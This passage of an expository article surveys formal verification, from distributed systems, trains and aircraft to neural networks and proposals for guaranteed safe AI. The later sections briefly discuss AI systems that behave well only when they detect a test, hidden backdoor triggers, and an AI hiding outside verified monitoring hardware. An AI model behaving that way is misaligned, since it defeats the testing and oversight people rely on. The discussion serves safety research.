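The most thorough way is a refinement proof, which connects the code to the design by mathematics. IronFleet, a project at Microsoft Research, did this for a library that keeps several servers in step, so that together they behave like one server that doesn't fail when a single machine does. The top-level specification describes that one imaginary server, which carries out commands one after another. Below it is a description of MultiPaxos, a protocol by which the real servers agree on the order of commands, and below that is the Dafny code. For each pair of neighbouring levels, the proof uses a function f that translates a lower state into an upper one. It shows that f translates every starting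 state into a permitted starting state, and that whenever the lower level can move from s to s′,

f(s) = f(s′), or the upper level can move from f(s) to f(s′)

Suppose the servers maintain a counter that stands at 4, and a customer asks them to add 1. The servers exchange several messages before they agree on the command. During this exchange f still gives 4, so the state in the specification does not change. Once they agree, f gives 5, which is a change the specification permits. If every step of the code either leaves the value of f unchanged or changes it in a permitted way, no run of the code can produce behaviour that the specification forbids.

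### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested how much these proofs achieve. They examined IronFleet and two other research systems with machine-checked proofs, Verdi and Chapar, whose code comes from the proof assistant Coq. They read the code and specifications, interfered with the network and file system while the programs ran, and checked whether bugs found in one system also occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs.

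They found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi, for example, regularly saves a snapshot of its data so that a server can recover after a crash. The unverified code that did this erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at that moment lost the data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates in a way that allows the network to drop or repeat them. A repeated update could overwrite a newer one.

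Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each command only once, so a program that met it could process the same payment twice. IronFleet's code did prevent such repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not regard it as a bug.

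The remaining three bugs were in the tools around the provers. IronFleet's build program misread the verifier's output and reported success if the solver crashed, even for a program that asserted a contradiction.

The same researchers looked through a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked, because such protocols are very hard to implement. The bugs in the verified systems were concentrated in a few hundred lines where verified code met everything else, so engineers know where to test. However, the sample is small, and all three verified systems were prototypes. Verified code can also fail in ways its proof does not cover. In one of Verdi's bugs,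 a function that Coq had generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed the server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

### The outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs across the internet lost contact with DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* traces the cause to the automation that manages DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the one in use. The failure then went as follows:

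1. One Enactor made this check, but had to retry several updates and fell far behind.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its own old one at DynamoDB's main address.
4. The fast Enactor then deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied, including the old plan now in use.

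DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any servers. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand, finishing at 2:25 a.m.

As in the lost write, a process acted on information that had gone out of date since the process read it. Outsiders soon reproduced the fault from Amazon's summary and some assumptions of their own. *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) was the first to do so. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), a researcher at MongoDB describes using ChatGPT to translate Younas's description into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as one step, so the fault could not occur in the model. When the researcher split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the model checker found a run that deleted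 the plan in use. Younas and the MongoDB researcher both knew what fault they were looking for, so their results don't show that they would have found it before the outage.

No proof or formal design check had covered this system. AWS's summary doesn't mention formal methods, but Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team discussed them in a talk (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Howard said his team had formal descriptions of many other parts of DynamoDB but not of the DNS automation. After the outage, the team wrote one in TLA+ with help from Amazon's AI assistant and found that the original design was correct. The code had departed from that design in small details over the years. Howard therefore thought a formal description written at the start would not necessarily have prevented the outage.

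The team then asked the assistant to compare the TLA+ description with the code that was running that night. Some of the differences it reported were harmless simplifications in the description, while others had led to the fault. The team repeated the comparison after fixing the code, and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October. Such a comparison is much quicker than a refinement proof, but it does not guarantee that the assistant finds every difference.

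Most of the disruption came after DynamoDB had recovered. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each of its physical machines and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had run out during the night. When EC2 tried to renew them all, the attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, which made the delays worse. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines that manage the leases, and EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m. Newcombe and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they did not know how to use formal methods to predict this kind of overload, which can cripple a system that has no logical error. Brooker and Desai report that AWS now studies such overloads with simulations, but that the tools are at an early stage. After the outage, AWS said it would add a set of tests for EC2's recovery process.

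## Case studies of trains, aircraft and robots

A train keeps moving while its software calculates, so a proof that it will stop in time must cover its motion as well as its code. Computer scientists call a system that combines the two a hybrid system. The software acts in steps, for example by switching on the brakes, and differential equations describe how the train's position and speed change continuously between steps.

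### A braking proof and a wet road

Suppose a car at position p drives at speed v towards an obstacle at position m, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate b. While it brakes,

p′ = v and v′ = −b

where a prime now marks a rate of change. The car stops after v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it needs v²/(2b) metres. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres.

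The controller can't wait until exactly 40 metres remain, because it checks the distance only at intervals. Suppose it checks every half second, and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. In half a second of acceleration the car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. At 20 m/s the controller may therefore allow acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away, and otherwise it brakes.

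The proof that a rule of this kind works at every speed uses the invariant

p + v²/(2b) ≤ m

The left side is the point where the car would stop if it braked now. During braking this point doesn't move, because its rate of change is v + v·v′/b = v − v = 0. During acceleration it moves forward, but the rule ensures it won't have passed m by the next check. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, the car never passes m either.

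KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, checks such arguments mechanically. According to *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), it splits a system into parts, proves properties of each and combines the results. It also searches for invariants automatically, though this may fail in practice.

If rain halves the braking rate to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. As with the thermostat's faulty sensor, the proof is still valid but one of its premises is false. A cautious designer could assume 2.5 m/s² from the start, but the car would then leave long gaps on dry roads. Even that assumption wouldn't be enough on ice, where a rate of 1 m/s² would mean a stopping distance of 200 metres.

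### Driverless trains on Paris line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 without drivers. Its supplier, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical part of the train control software with the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial had created. A developer using B starts with an abstract description of the system and an invariant, such as "no two trains occupy the same section of track". The developer then refines the description in stages until it is detailed enough for a tool to translate into a program, in this case an Ada program.

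Each stage produces proof obligations, which are statements the developer must prove before going on. Suppose an operation lets a train enter a section only if the section is free. The developer must prove that if no two trains share a section before the operation, none do afterwards. If the developer forgets the condition, that statement is false and the proof fails. At later stages, each more detailed version also needs a refinement proof, like IronFleet's.

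Abrial published figures for the project in 2006. The developers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada, and had to discharge 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved all but 8.1% of these automatically, and proving the rest took about seven person-months. The team did no unit tests, which check each routine separately, but still tested the system as a whole. Patrick Behm and colleagues, who worked on the project, reported in 1999 that nobody had found a bug in the proved software during those tests or in service. In 2007 Thierry Lecomte and colleagues wrote that the software was still at version 1.0.

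This is a very good record for software of that size, although there is no unproved version of line 14 to compare it with. Railways are also easier to describe than roads. The operator decides which trains enter the track, the signalling rules are already written down, and a train that detects a problem can usually stop. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* also describes extensive use of model checking on railway signalling.

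The B proofs treat facts about the line, such as where its sections begin and end, as given constants. An incorrect constant would be a false assumption, like an incorrect braking rate. Michael Leuschel and colleagues described in 2009 how Siemens, which had taken over Matra's business, used a tool called ProB to check automatically that the data for a particular line had the properties the proofs assumed. Somebody still has to check that the data match the actual track.

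### The counterexamples in ACAS X

An aircraft can't stop to avoid a collision, so ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners, gives the pilot one of 16 vertical advisories, such as to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. Its developers gave a computer a probabilistic description of how aircraft move, with a large penalty for near-collisions and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The computer calculated a table that scores every advisory in each of many situations. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined a version whose table has two parts, one with about 700,000 points and the other with about 38 million.

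The team worked with the developers and had an unusually clear specification. A near-collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can always prevent this, since the aircraft may already be too close. The team therefore calculated a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near-collision.

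For example, suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet a second, and one pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). The team assumed that a pilot starts to comply within five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared. If the aircraft stays level for those five seconds, it then takes 3.1 seconds to reach the advised rate, by which time it has gained 39 feet. It takes another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61. The two aircraft must therefore be at least

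500 + 10.5 × 800 = 8,900 feet

apart when the advisory arrives. (The full calculation is stricter, because it lets the pilot climb or descend at up to a third of g before complying.)

Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera to prove that the regions are correct. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a version of their theorem, which in simplified form is

safe at the start → [(advise safely; fly)*] no near-collision

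The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The proof doesn't use the table, so it also applies to later versions of ACAS X. The team then compared the table with the safe regions point by point. Some entries were provably safe, but others were counterexamples, situations in which following the advisory could lead to a near-collision. The team reported these to the developers.

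Not every counterexample was a defect, because the comparison rejected any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even if ACAS X would soon have replaced it. Suppose two aircraft approach at the same height and the advisory is only "do not descend". A pilot who stays level obeys it and will still collide, but an order to climb a few seconds later might prevent the collision. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore also accepted an advisory if a later one could still correct it. Even with this looser test they found unexpected behaviour, and they discuss cases in which the real system's advice conflicts with their theorem.

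Both analyses assume that the sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. A pilot who sees another aircraft coming may well turn, although the team argues that most planes fly straight most of the time. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the restriction by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions. It identifies conditions under which the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

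### HACMS and its attackers

In HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, the environment included people trying to take over the vehicle. Researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a team of professional hackers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

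The researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, mostly in a restricted language that prevents certain errors, and proved three properties of the result:

- The program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which rules out the many attacks that depend on this.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

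The hackers had the source code and the design documents, and tried for another six weeks to break in by radio. They failed.

In the next phase the researchers added a second computer to the quadcopter. It ran unverified camera software under Linux alongside the verified code for communicating with the ground. The seL4 kernel, whose proof took 11 person-years, kept the two apart. This time the hackers started with full administrator rights inside Linux. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't get out of their partition or disturb the flight. They couldn't break out on the Little Bird either, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

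Six weeks of failed attacks don't prove that the vehicles are secure, but hackers given the same amount of time had broken into the original versions. The researchers also ruled out only specific attacks. Fisher and colleagues assume that the hardware is correct and that attackers have no physical access to the vehicle. Attackers could still have jammed messages, since the third property covers only those that arrive, or sent commands using stolen valid credentials. DARPA says that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the tools.

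### "On the ground" at Warsaw

In the last phase of HACMS, researchers gave the Little Bird a verified routine that determines whether the aircraft is on the ground. Fisher and colleagues report a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what its specification says. A 1993 accident shows how a specification of this condition can go wrong.

On 14 September that year, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. It was flying fast, with a tailwind its crew didn't expect, and touched down well along the runway. To stop, an A320 raises panels on its wings, called spoilers, reverses its engines' thrust and brakes its wheels. Spoilers or reversed thrust can be disastrous in flight. A Boeing 767 had crashed in Thailand two years earlier after one engine reversed in the air, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's software therefore kept the ground spoilers down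 until this condition held:

on the ground ⇔ both main landing-gear legs bear weight, or the wheels turn faster than 72 knots

Thrust reversal also needed weight on both legs. The crew had expected a crosswind and banked slightly to compensate, so the right leg touched the runway about nine seconds before the left. The wheels slid on a film of water and didn't spin up. The aircraft travelled about 750 metres along the 2,800-metre runway before the spoilers and reversers began to deploy, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. It ran off the end and hit an embankment, killing two people. The Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions, but also said that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its braking systems.

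The software met its specification, but the specification assumed that an aircraft on the runway has weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels, and for nine seconds this was false. Loosening the condition isn't a simple fix, because it makes deployment in the air more likely. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that Airbus later proved properties of much of the A380's flight control and guidance unit, but someone still has to choose the right properties to prove.

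### Checking the assumptions while the vehicle moves

A car's designer can't rule out a wet road, but the car can measure how quickly it is slowing down. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, takes a verified hybrid system and derives a monitor that checks such measurements at run time. The monitor is a formula that compares successive measurements, and ModelPlex also proves that whenever the formula is true, the environment model allows the observed change.

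If the braking proof assumes a rate of at least b, part of the monitor is

v⁺ ≤ v − b·t

where v⁺ is the speed t seconds after the car had speed v. On a dry road with b = 5, the car slows from 20 to 19.5 m/s in a tenth of a second, and the formula is true. On the wet road it slows only to 19.75, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The car can then switch to a fallback, normally full braking. In this case the brakes are already on, and the car is about 38 metres from the obstacle but needs 78 to stop, so a collision is unavoidable even though the monitor raised the alarm almost immediately. The original proof guarantees nothing about the fallback once real conditions fall outside the environment model. An earlier alarm is more useful, for instance when light braking half a kilometre from the obstacle shows that the road is slippery.

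ModelPlex can also derive a monitor that checks the controller's commands before they take effect. If a command breaks the rule for safe acceleration, the car brakes instead. The controller then needs no proof, however complicated it is, provided that the environment model holds and the sensors are accurate enough. This makes the method attractive for controllers that use machine learning.

### What competitors prove about neural networks

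A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, so there is no readable algorithm. Verification tools instead try to prove that every input within certain limits gives an output within certain limits. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. If x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 2 and 3, then y − x lies between 1 and 3. The ranges can become too wide because this method ignores how neurons are related. If two neurons both compute x, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1. Tools therefore keep track of some of the relations between neurons and divide difficult cases into smaller ones.

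*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 entrants in the latest annual contest between such tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up's developers wrote their tool in two months with an AI coding assistant.

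The tasks vary greatly in size and meaning:

| Task | Network size | What the tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters | The network gives suitable turn advice throughout a range of positions and speeds |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Small changes to a given photograph don't change the sign the network reports |
| YOLO, simplified | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | Under small changes to an image, the network still finds the same object at least once |
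| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 don't change the label |

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, replaces the large score table with neural networks. The networks' five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so people can write meaningful rules about them. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, count about 50 verified safety properties, including that the network gives no alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They point out that these properties don't prove that the aircraft stay apart, because a collision depends on the cumulative effect of many decisions.

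For images, most proofs concern robustness to small changes in particular pictures. A tool might prove that a photograph of a stop sign keeps its label if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof does not cover another photograph of the same sign, or the same photograph with a branch across it. Robustness can also be hard to achieve. When pixels could change by up to 8, one network trained for provable robustness classified 57% of a standard set of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for only 35%.

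Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though most of these failures came from a single entrant with a late bug. Ladner and colleagues want future competitors to produce proofs that others can check. They also note that many tools assume exact arithmetic while real networks round, so the result in a borderline case can depend on the machine that runs the network.

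### Why nobody can specify "detect every pedestrian"

A proof that a driverless car's camera system detects every pedestrian needs a formal statement of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Faster tools therefore wouldn't be enough to verify the system. The statement would have to cover a child half hidden by a parked van and a person in a carnival costume, and exclude people on posters and reflections in shop windows. Engineers train a network on labelled examples because people can recognise a pedestrian much more easily than they can define one. If engineers could write such a definition, they could program it directly and wouldn't need to train a network.

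Engineers can specify the car's overall behaviour instead. They might assume that the camera system reports every pedestrian within 80 metres, with an error of at most one metre, and then prove that the car brakes in time. The proof shows what the camera system must achieve, but evidence that it does so on real streets has to come from testing.

The same difficulty arises when an AI agent writes a robot's program, tests it and revises it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and argues that trustworthy evidence about what the programs do is increasingly a limiting factor. Software usually comes with tests that an agent can run after every edit, but a robot's program has to run on the robot or in a simulator, and something then has to judge whether it succeeded. The best of 13 AI judges in one benchmark had a balanced accuracy (the average of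 its accuracy on good outcomes and on bad ones) of only 77%. In another study, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success test that contradicted the instruction or added a condition to it.

Feedback from trials helps. In one system, an engine that recorded and reran attempts, together with a library of past solutions, raised the success rate in simulated tasks from 14% to 62%. Li and colleagues list formal checks among the ways to judge a program without running it on a robot. They note that a model can replace the real equipment when trials on it aren't permitted, though a gap remains between the two.

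## Theoretical arguments about the physical world

Better measurements and specifications may ease problems such as rain changing a car's braking rate, or nobody being able to state exactly which images show a pedestrian. But in the 1980s, two philosophers argued that no proof could ever remove such problems entirely. The dispute has revived now that some researchers want mathematical guarantees for advanced AI.

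### The moon over Thule

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) concludes that a proof of the software at the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, would not have prevented its false alarm of 5 October 1960. The station reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States, but its radar had picked up its own signals, reflected by the rising moon.

Smith's reason is that programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of the same simplified picture of the world. If that picture omits the moon, the specification omits it too, and the program can still meet the specification perfectly. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". How the picture relates to the world is a separate question, and he said nobody had a theory of it. Simulations don't answer it either, because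 programmers build them from the same picture.

He also thought that people could rarely write down everything they want. A contract for a refrigerator might require it to stay between 3 and 6 degrees and use at most 200 watts. The buyer would also object if it flung things out whenever the door opened, but wouldn't think to put that in the contract. The contract would also have to describe proper use, or the buyer could put a running toaster inside and complain about the temperature.

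Smith saw some value in proofs, since trying to construct one often exposes mistakes. But he regarded a proof as extra insurance on top of long experience with a system in its real setting. Nobody could get such experience with a system for fighting a nuclear war, so he suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

### Fetzer and the replies of 1989

James Fetzer's objection, in *Program verification* (1988), was about the computer itself. He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, which people can prove things about conclusively, whereas a running program causes physical events. People learn about causes only from experience, which never gives certainty. They can prove what (200 + 100) mod 256 is, but not what a particular chip will output tomorrow, because a transistor may fail before then. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a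 program's performance was impossible even in theory.

Fetzer's article drew furious letters, some accusing the journal's editor of irresponsibility. In September 1989, the logician Jon Barwise described the more thoughtful replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. William Bevier and two colleagues pointed out that engineers can describe a computer all the way down to its logic gates, and that a physical gate differs very little from the Boolean function that describes it. They argued that anyone who refused to apply the function to the physical gate would have to reject physics too, since physicists also apply mathematics to real objects. They wanted accurate predictions and did not claim certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that advocates had oversold verification, and that Fetzer had treated a proof as an explanation of why a program works when it is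 only evidence that the program works.

Barwise traced much of the quarrel to the Fallacy of Identification, his name for confusing a mathematical model with the thing it describes. A theorem about a program is applied mathematics, and can be trusted as far as the model fits the machine. The fit is unusually good for computers, because people design them and understand how they work. Barwise therefore rejected Fetzer's pessimism about programs.

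He was much less confident about whole systems, which also include an environment and users. A designer might need to know what a user believes about the program, what she wants from it and whether she can handle a mouse. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He thought many bugs in released software arise because nobody anticipated some situation or use.

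Even the position under attack, Tony Hoare's, was more modest than it had seemed. Barwise had quoted Hoare's claim that one can deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in and said that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". He added that Hoare had later made a bolder statement, that computers are mathematical machines, and had then admitted that all the actual evidence was against it.

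Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that verification is impossible. Some specifications are true whatever happens, such as "the light is on or it is not on", and one step of logic proves that any program meets them. This disproves the claim as literally stated, but such a specification rules nothing out. Proving that the light comes on within a second requires facts about the bulb and the wiring.

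By 1990 the two sides largely agreed on the logic. Fetzer (1990), summing up the debate online, contrasted the view that proofs give an absolute guarantee with the view that they give only relative evidence, and said the issue was how confident people need to be. One participant replied that he agreed with almost all of the summary. On the other side, Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, readily accepts that proofs rest on assumptions. He says people must deal with every assumption somehow, but not necessarily by formal verification.

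They still disagreed about how much the conditions matter. Later failures support Smith, and Barwise's caution about environments, more than Fetzer. The Airbus at Warsaw and the Wi-Fi devices open to KRACK carried out their instructions correctly, but the designers or the verifiers had left something out. Rowhammer, in which reading one row of memory flips bits in the next, is closer to what Fetzer had in mind.

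### A fuller description is still a description

The obvious remedy at Thule was to add the moon to the description, but the new version would depend on the assumption that only missiles, aircraft and the moon return strong echoes, which could also be wrong. Other failures of the warning system had nothing to do with echoes. An attempt to override the moonrise alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. On another occasion, an operator loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a spare computer, which then happened to take over from the main one. A designer can add cables and tapes to the description, but any finite list of relevant facts also depends on the unwritten assumption that nothing else matters.

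Instead of lengthening the list, one could try to prove an assumption A from some deeper fact B, such as a law of physics. In the notation used for the thermostat,

if B ⊢ A and A, S ⊢ R, then B, S ⊢ R

The requirement R now depends on assuming B rather than A. One could try to prove B from a still deeper fact, and so on. But unless R is true by logic alone, some assumption always remains that people have to judge by observation, as they judge scientific theories.

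Some assumptions in this regress are riskier than others. Astronomers can predict the moon's position very accurately, so relying on their tables is much safer than assuming that nothing else in the sky reflects radar. Engineers can reasonably stop once they reach assumptions that they have tested well by measurement. It is much harder to see where they could stop for an AI system that acts among people, markets and living cells.

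### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most developed case that they can. Tests alone aren't enough, they argue, because an AI system might behave well only when it detects a test, or someone might have hidden a trigger in it that no tester will find. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful systems to provide positive evidence of safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% a decade. (Engineers achieved this with approximate theories, without complete descriptions of each bridge.)

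The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system or its outputs against both.

Take an AI system that proposes doses of a drug. The specification says that the concentration in the patient's blood must stay below 2 milligrams per litre. The world model says that it is now at most 1, and that a dose spreads through a volume of between 30 and 50 litres, depending on the patient. The verifier must allow for the smallest volume, so it accepts a dose D (in milligrams) only if

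1 + D/30 ≤ 2

which means at most 30 milligrams. As with a monitor that checks a car controller's commands, it doesn't matter how the AI system arrived at the dose. The verifier would refuse 40 milligrams, even though a patient with a volume of 50 litres would reach only 1.8. If a patient turned up with a volume of 20 litres, an approved dose of 30 milligrams could raise the concentration to 2.5.

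A verifier may also give a bound on the probability of harm in place of a definite yes or no. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps as long as the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The probability that the system really does meet the specification is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. We have to estimate ε from evidence about the world, which is especially hard when someone is trying to cause harm, because an attacker looks for the cases that the model gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar objection to relying on tests.

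The same approach can cover people without a theory of human behaviour. A world model can allow a person any of a set of actions, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever one the person takes. This may make the system very cautious. If the model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the proof may succeed only for a car that drives very slowly past every pavement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using rigorous models for parts such as sensors and weaker ones for social effects.

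They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- **Uncertainty.** A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee.
- **Dangerous AI needs accurate models too.** Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world should be possible too.
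- **Every method makes assumptions.** Any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

The last of these is right, but it only shows that other methods share the problem. The middle one is weaker, because an attacker has to predict only the route it takes, while a proof of safety must cover every route an attacker could take. Allowing for uncertainty is sensible, but a guarantee that accurately reflects the uncertainty may be too weak to justify using the system.

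### Can physics limit an adversary?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made a bolder argument in 2023. They said that no adversary, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or prove a false theorem, so if people build machines whose safety follows from those laws, greater intelligence won't help an adversary defeat them.

Suppose an AI chip is allowed to run only within 150 kilometres of a certain server. To check this, the server sends the chip a random number and requires a digitally signed reply within a thousandth of a second. Light travels about 300 kilometres in that time, so whatever sent the reply must be within 150 kilometres, and no amount of intelligence can change this. But the reply shows where the chip is only if nobody has copied its signing key into another device near the server. The speed of light doesn't prevent copying,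 so engineers would have to make the chip protect its key, for instance by erasing it when someone tampers with the casing.

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both proposals. His most basic objection was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have precise higher-level models of fluids, materials and circuits. Yet nobody predicts how water freezes from particle physics alone. Scientists combine theory with measurements made at many scales, and engineers add safety margins for what they can't calculate. Knowing the fundamental laws is therefore not enough to produce a usable world model, especially of a society.

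Dickson also argued that the threats that matter most are too complex to simulate. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if a simulation's rules were perfect, someone would have to measure the starting conditions, and Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of one human brain. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying in a footnote that perfect physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because this also depends on facts about human cells.

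Omohundro's main answer was that people can design systems to be verifiable, and needn't verify whatever already exists. When a reader asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain always acts safely, he said that he was concentrating on protecting infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and hardware, against attacks by AI. This greatly reduces what people have to model. Proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make anything harmful would require a vast theory of biology, whereas proving that its software refuses every sequence on a fixed list only requires comparing strings of letters. However, the list won't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

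Proving that a system is secure against attack is also different from proving that it does no harm. A programmer may be able to prove that no message can take over a program. Proving that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database is much harder, because the proof would have to cover every database the program might contact.

Dickson also objected that a guarantee about a machine requires continual inspection. A buyer can recheck the proof for a DNA synthesizer, but can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, or will still match it next year. Omohundro's answer relies on more verified hardware, including sensors that provably report only specified events, so that rival parties could agree to have them installed. He admitted that an AI system hiding outside a network of such hardware could be a huge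 problem, and thought the years before the network existed would be the most dangerous.

Omohundro and Dickson also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought that modelling and specification were harder and that an AI capable of transforming them would arrive too late.

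In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related complaint. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on generated inputs, and favours verification as one method among several. In his view, a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers used that time to ask directly what could go wrong and why. He also considers neural networks with billions of parameters far too large for today's verifiers. This last objection applies to proofs about the network itself, but not to checking each output, as in the drug example.

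Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ordinary software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using both. And someone can easily turn a system that only gives advice into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

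### What changed at ARIA

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work of this kind since 2024, in a programme that Dalrymple directed first and Nora Ammann, another of his co-authors, directs now. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that the original thesis had two aims. ARIA would demonstrate AI systems working under mathematical guarantees in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, and so help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which checks what the system does against a formal model and specification.

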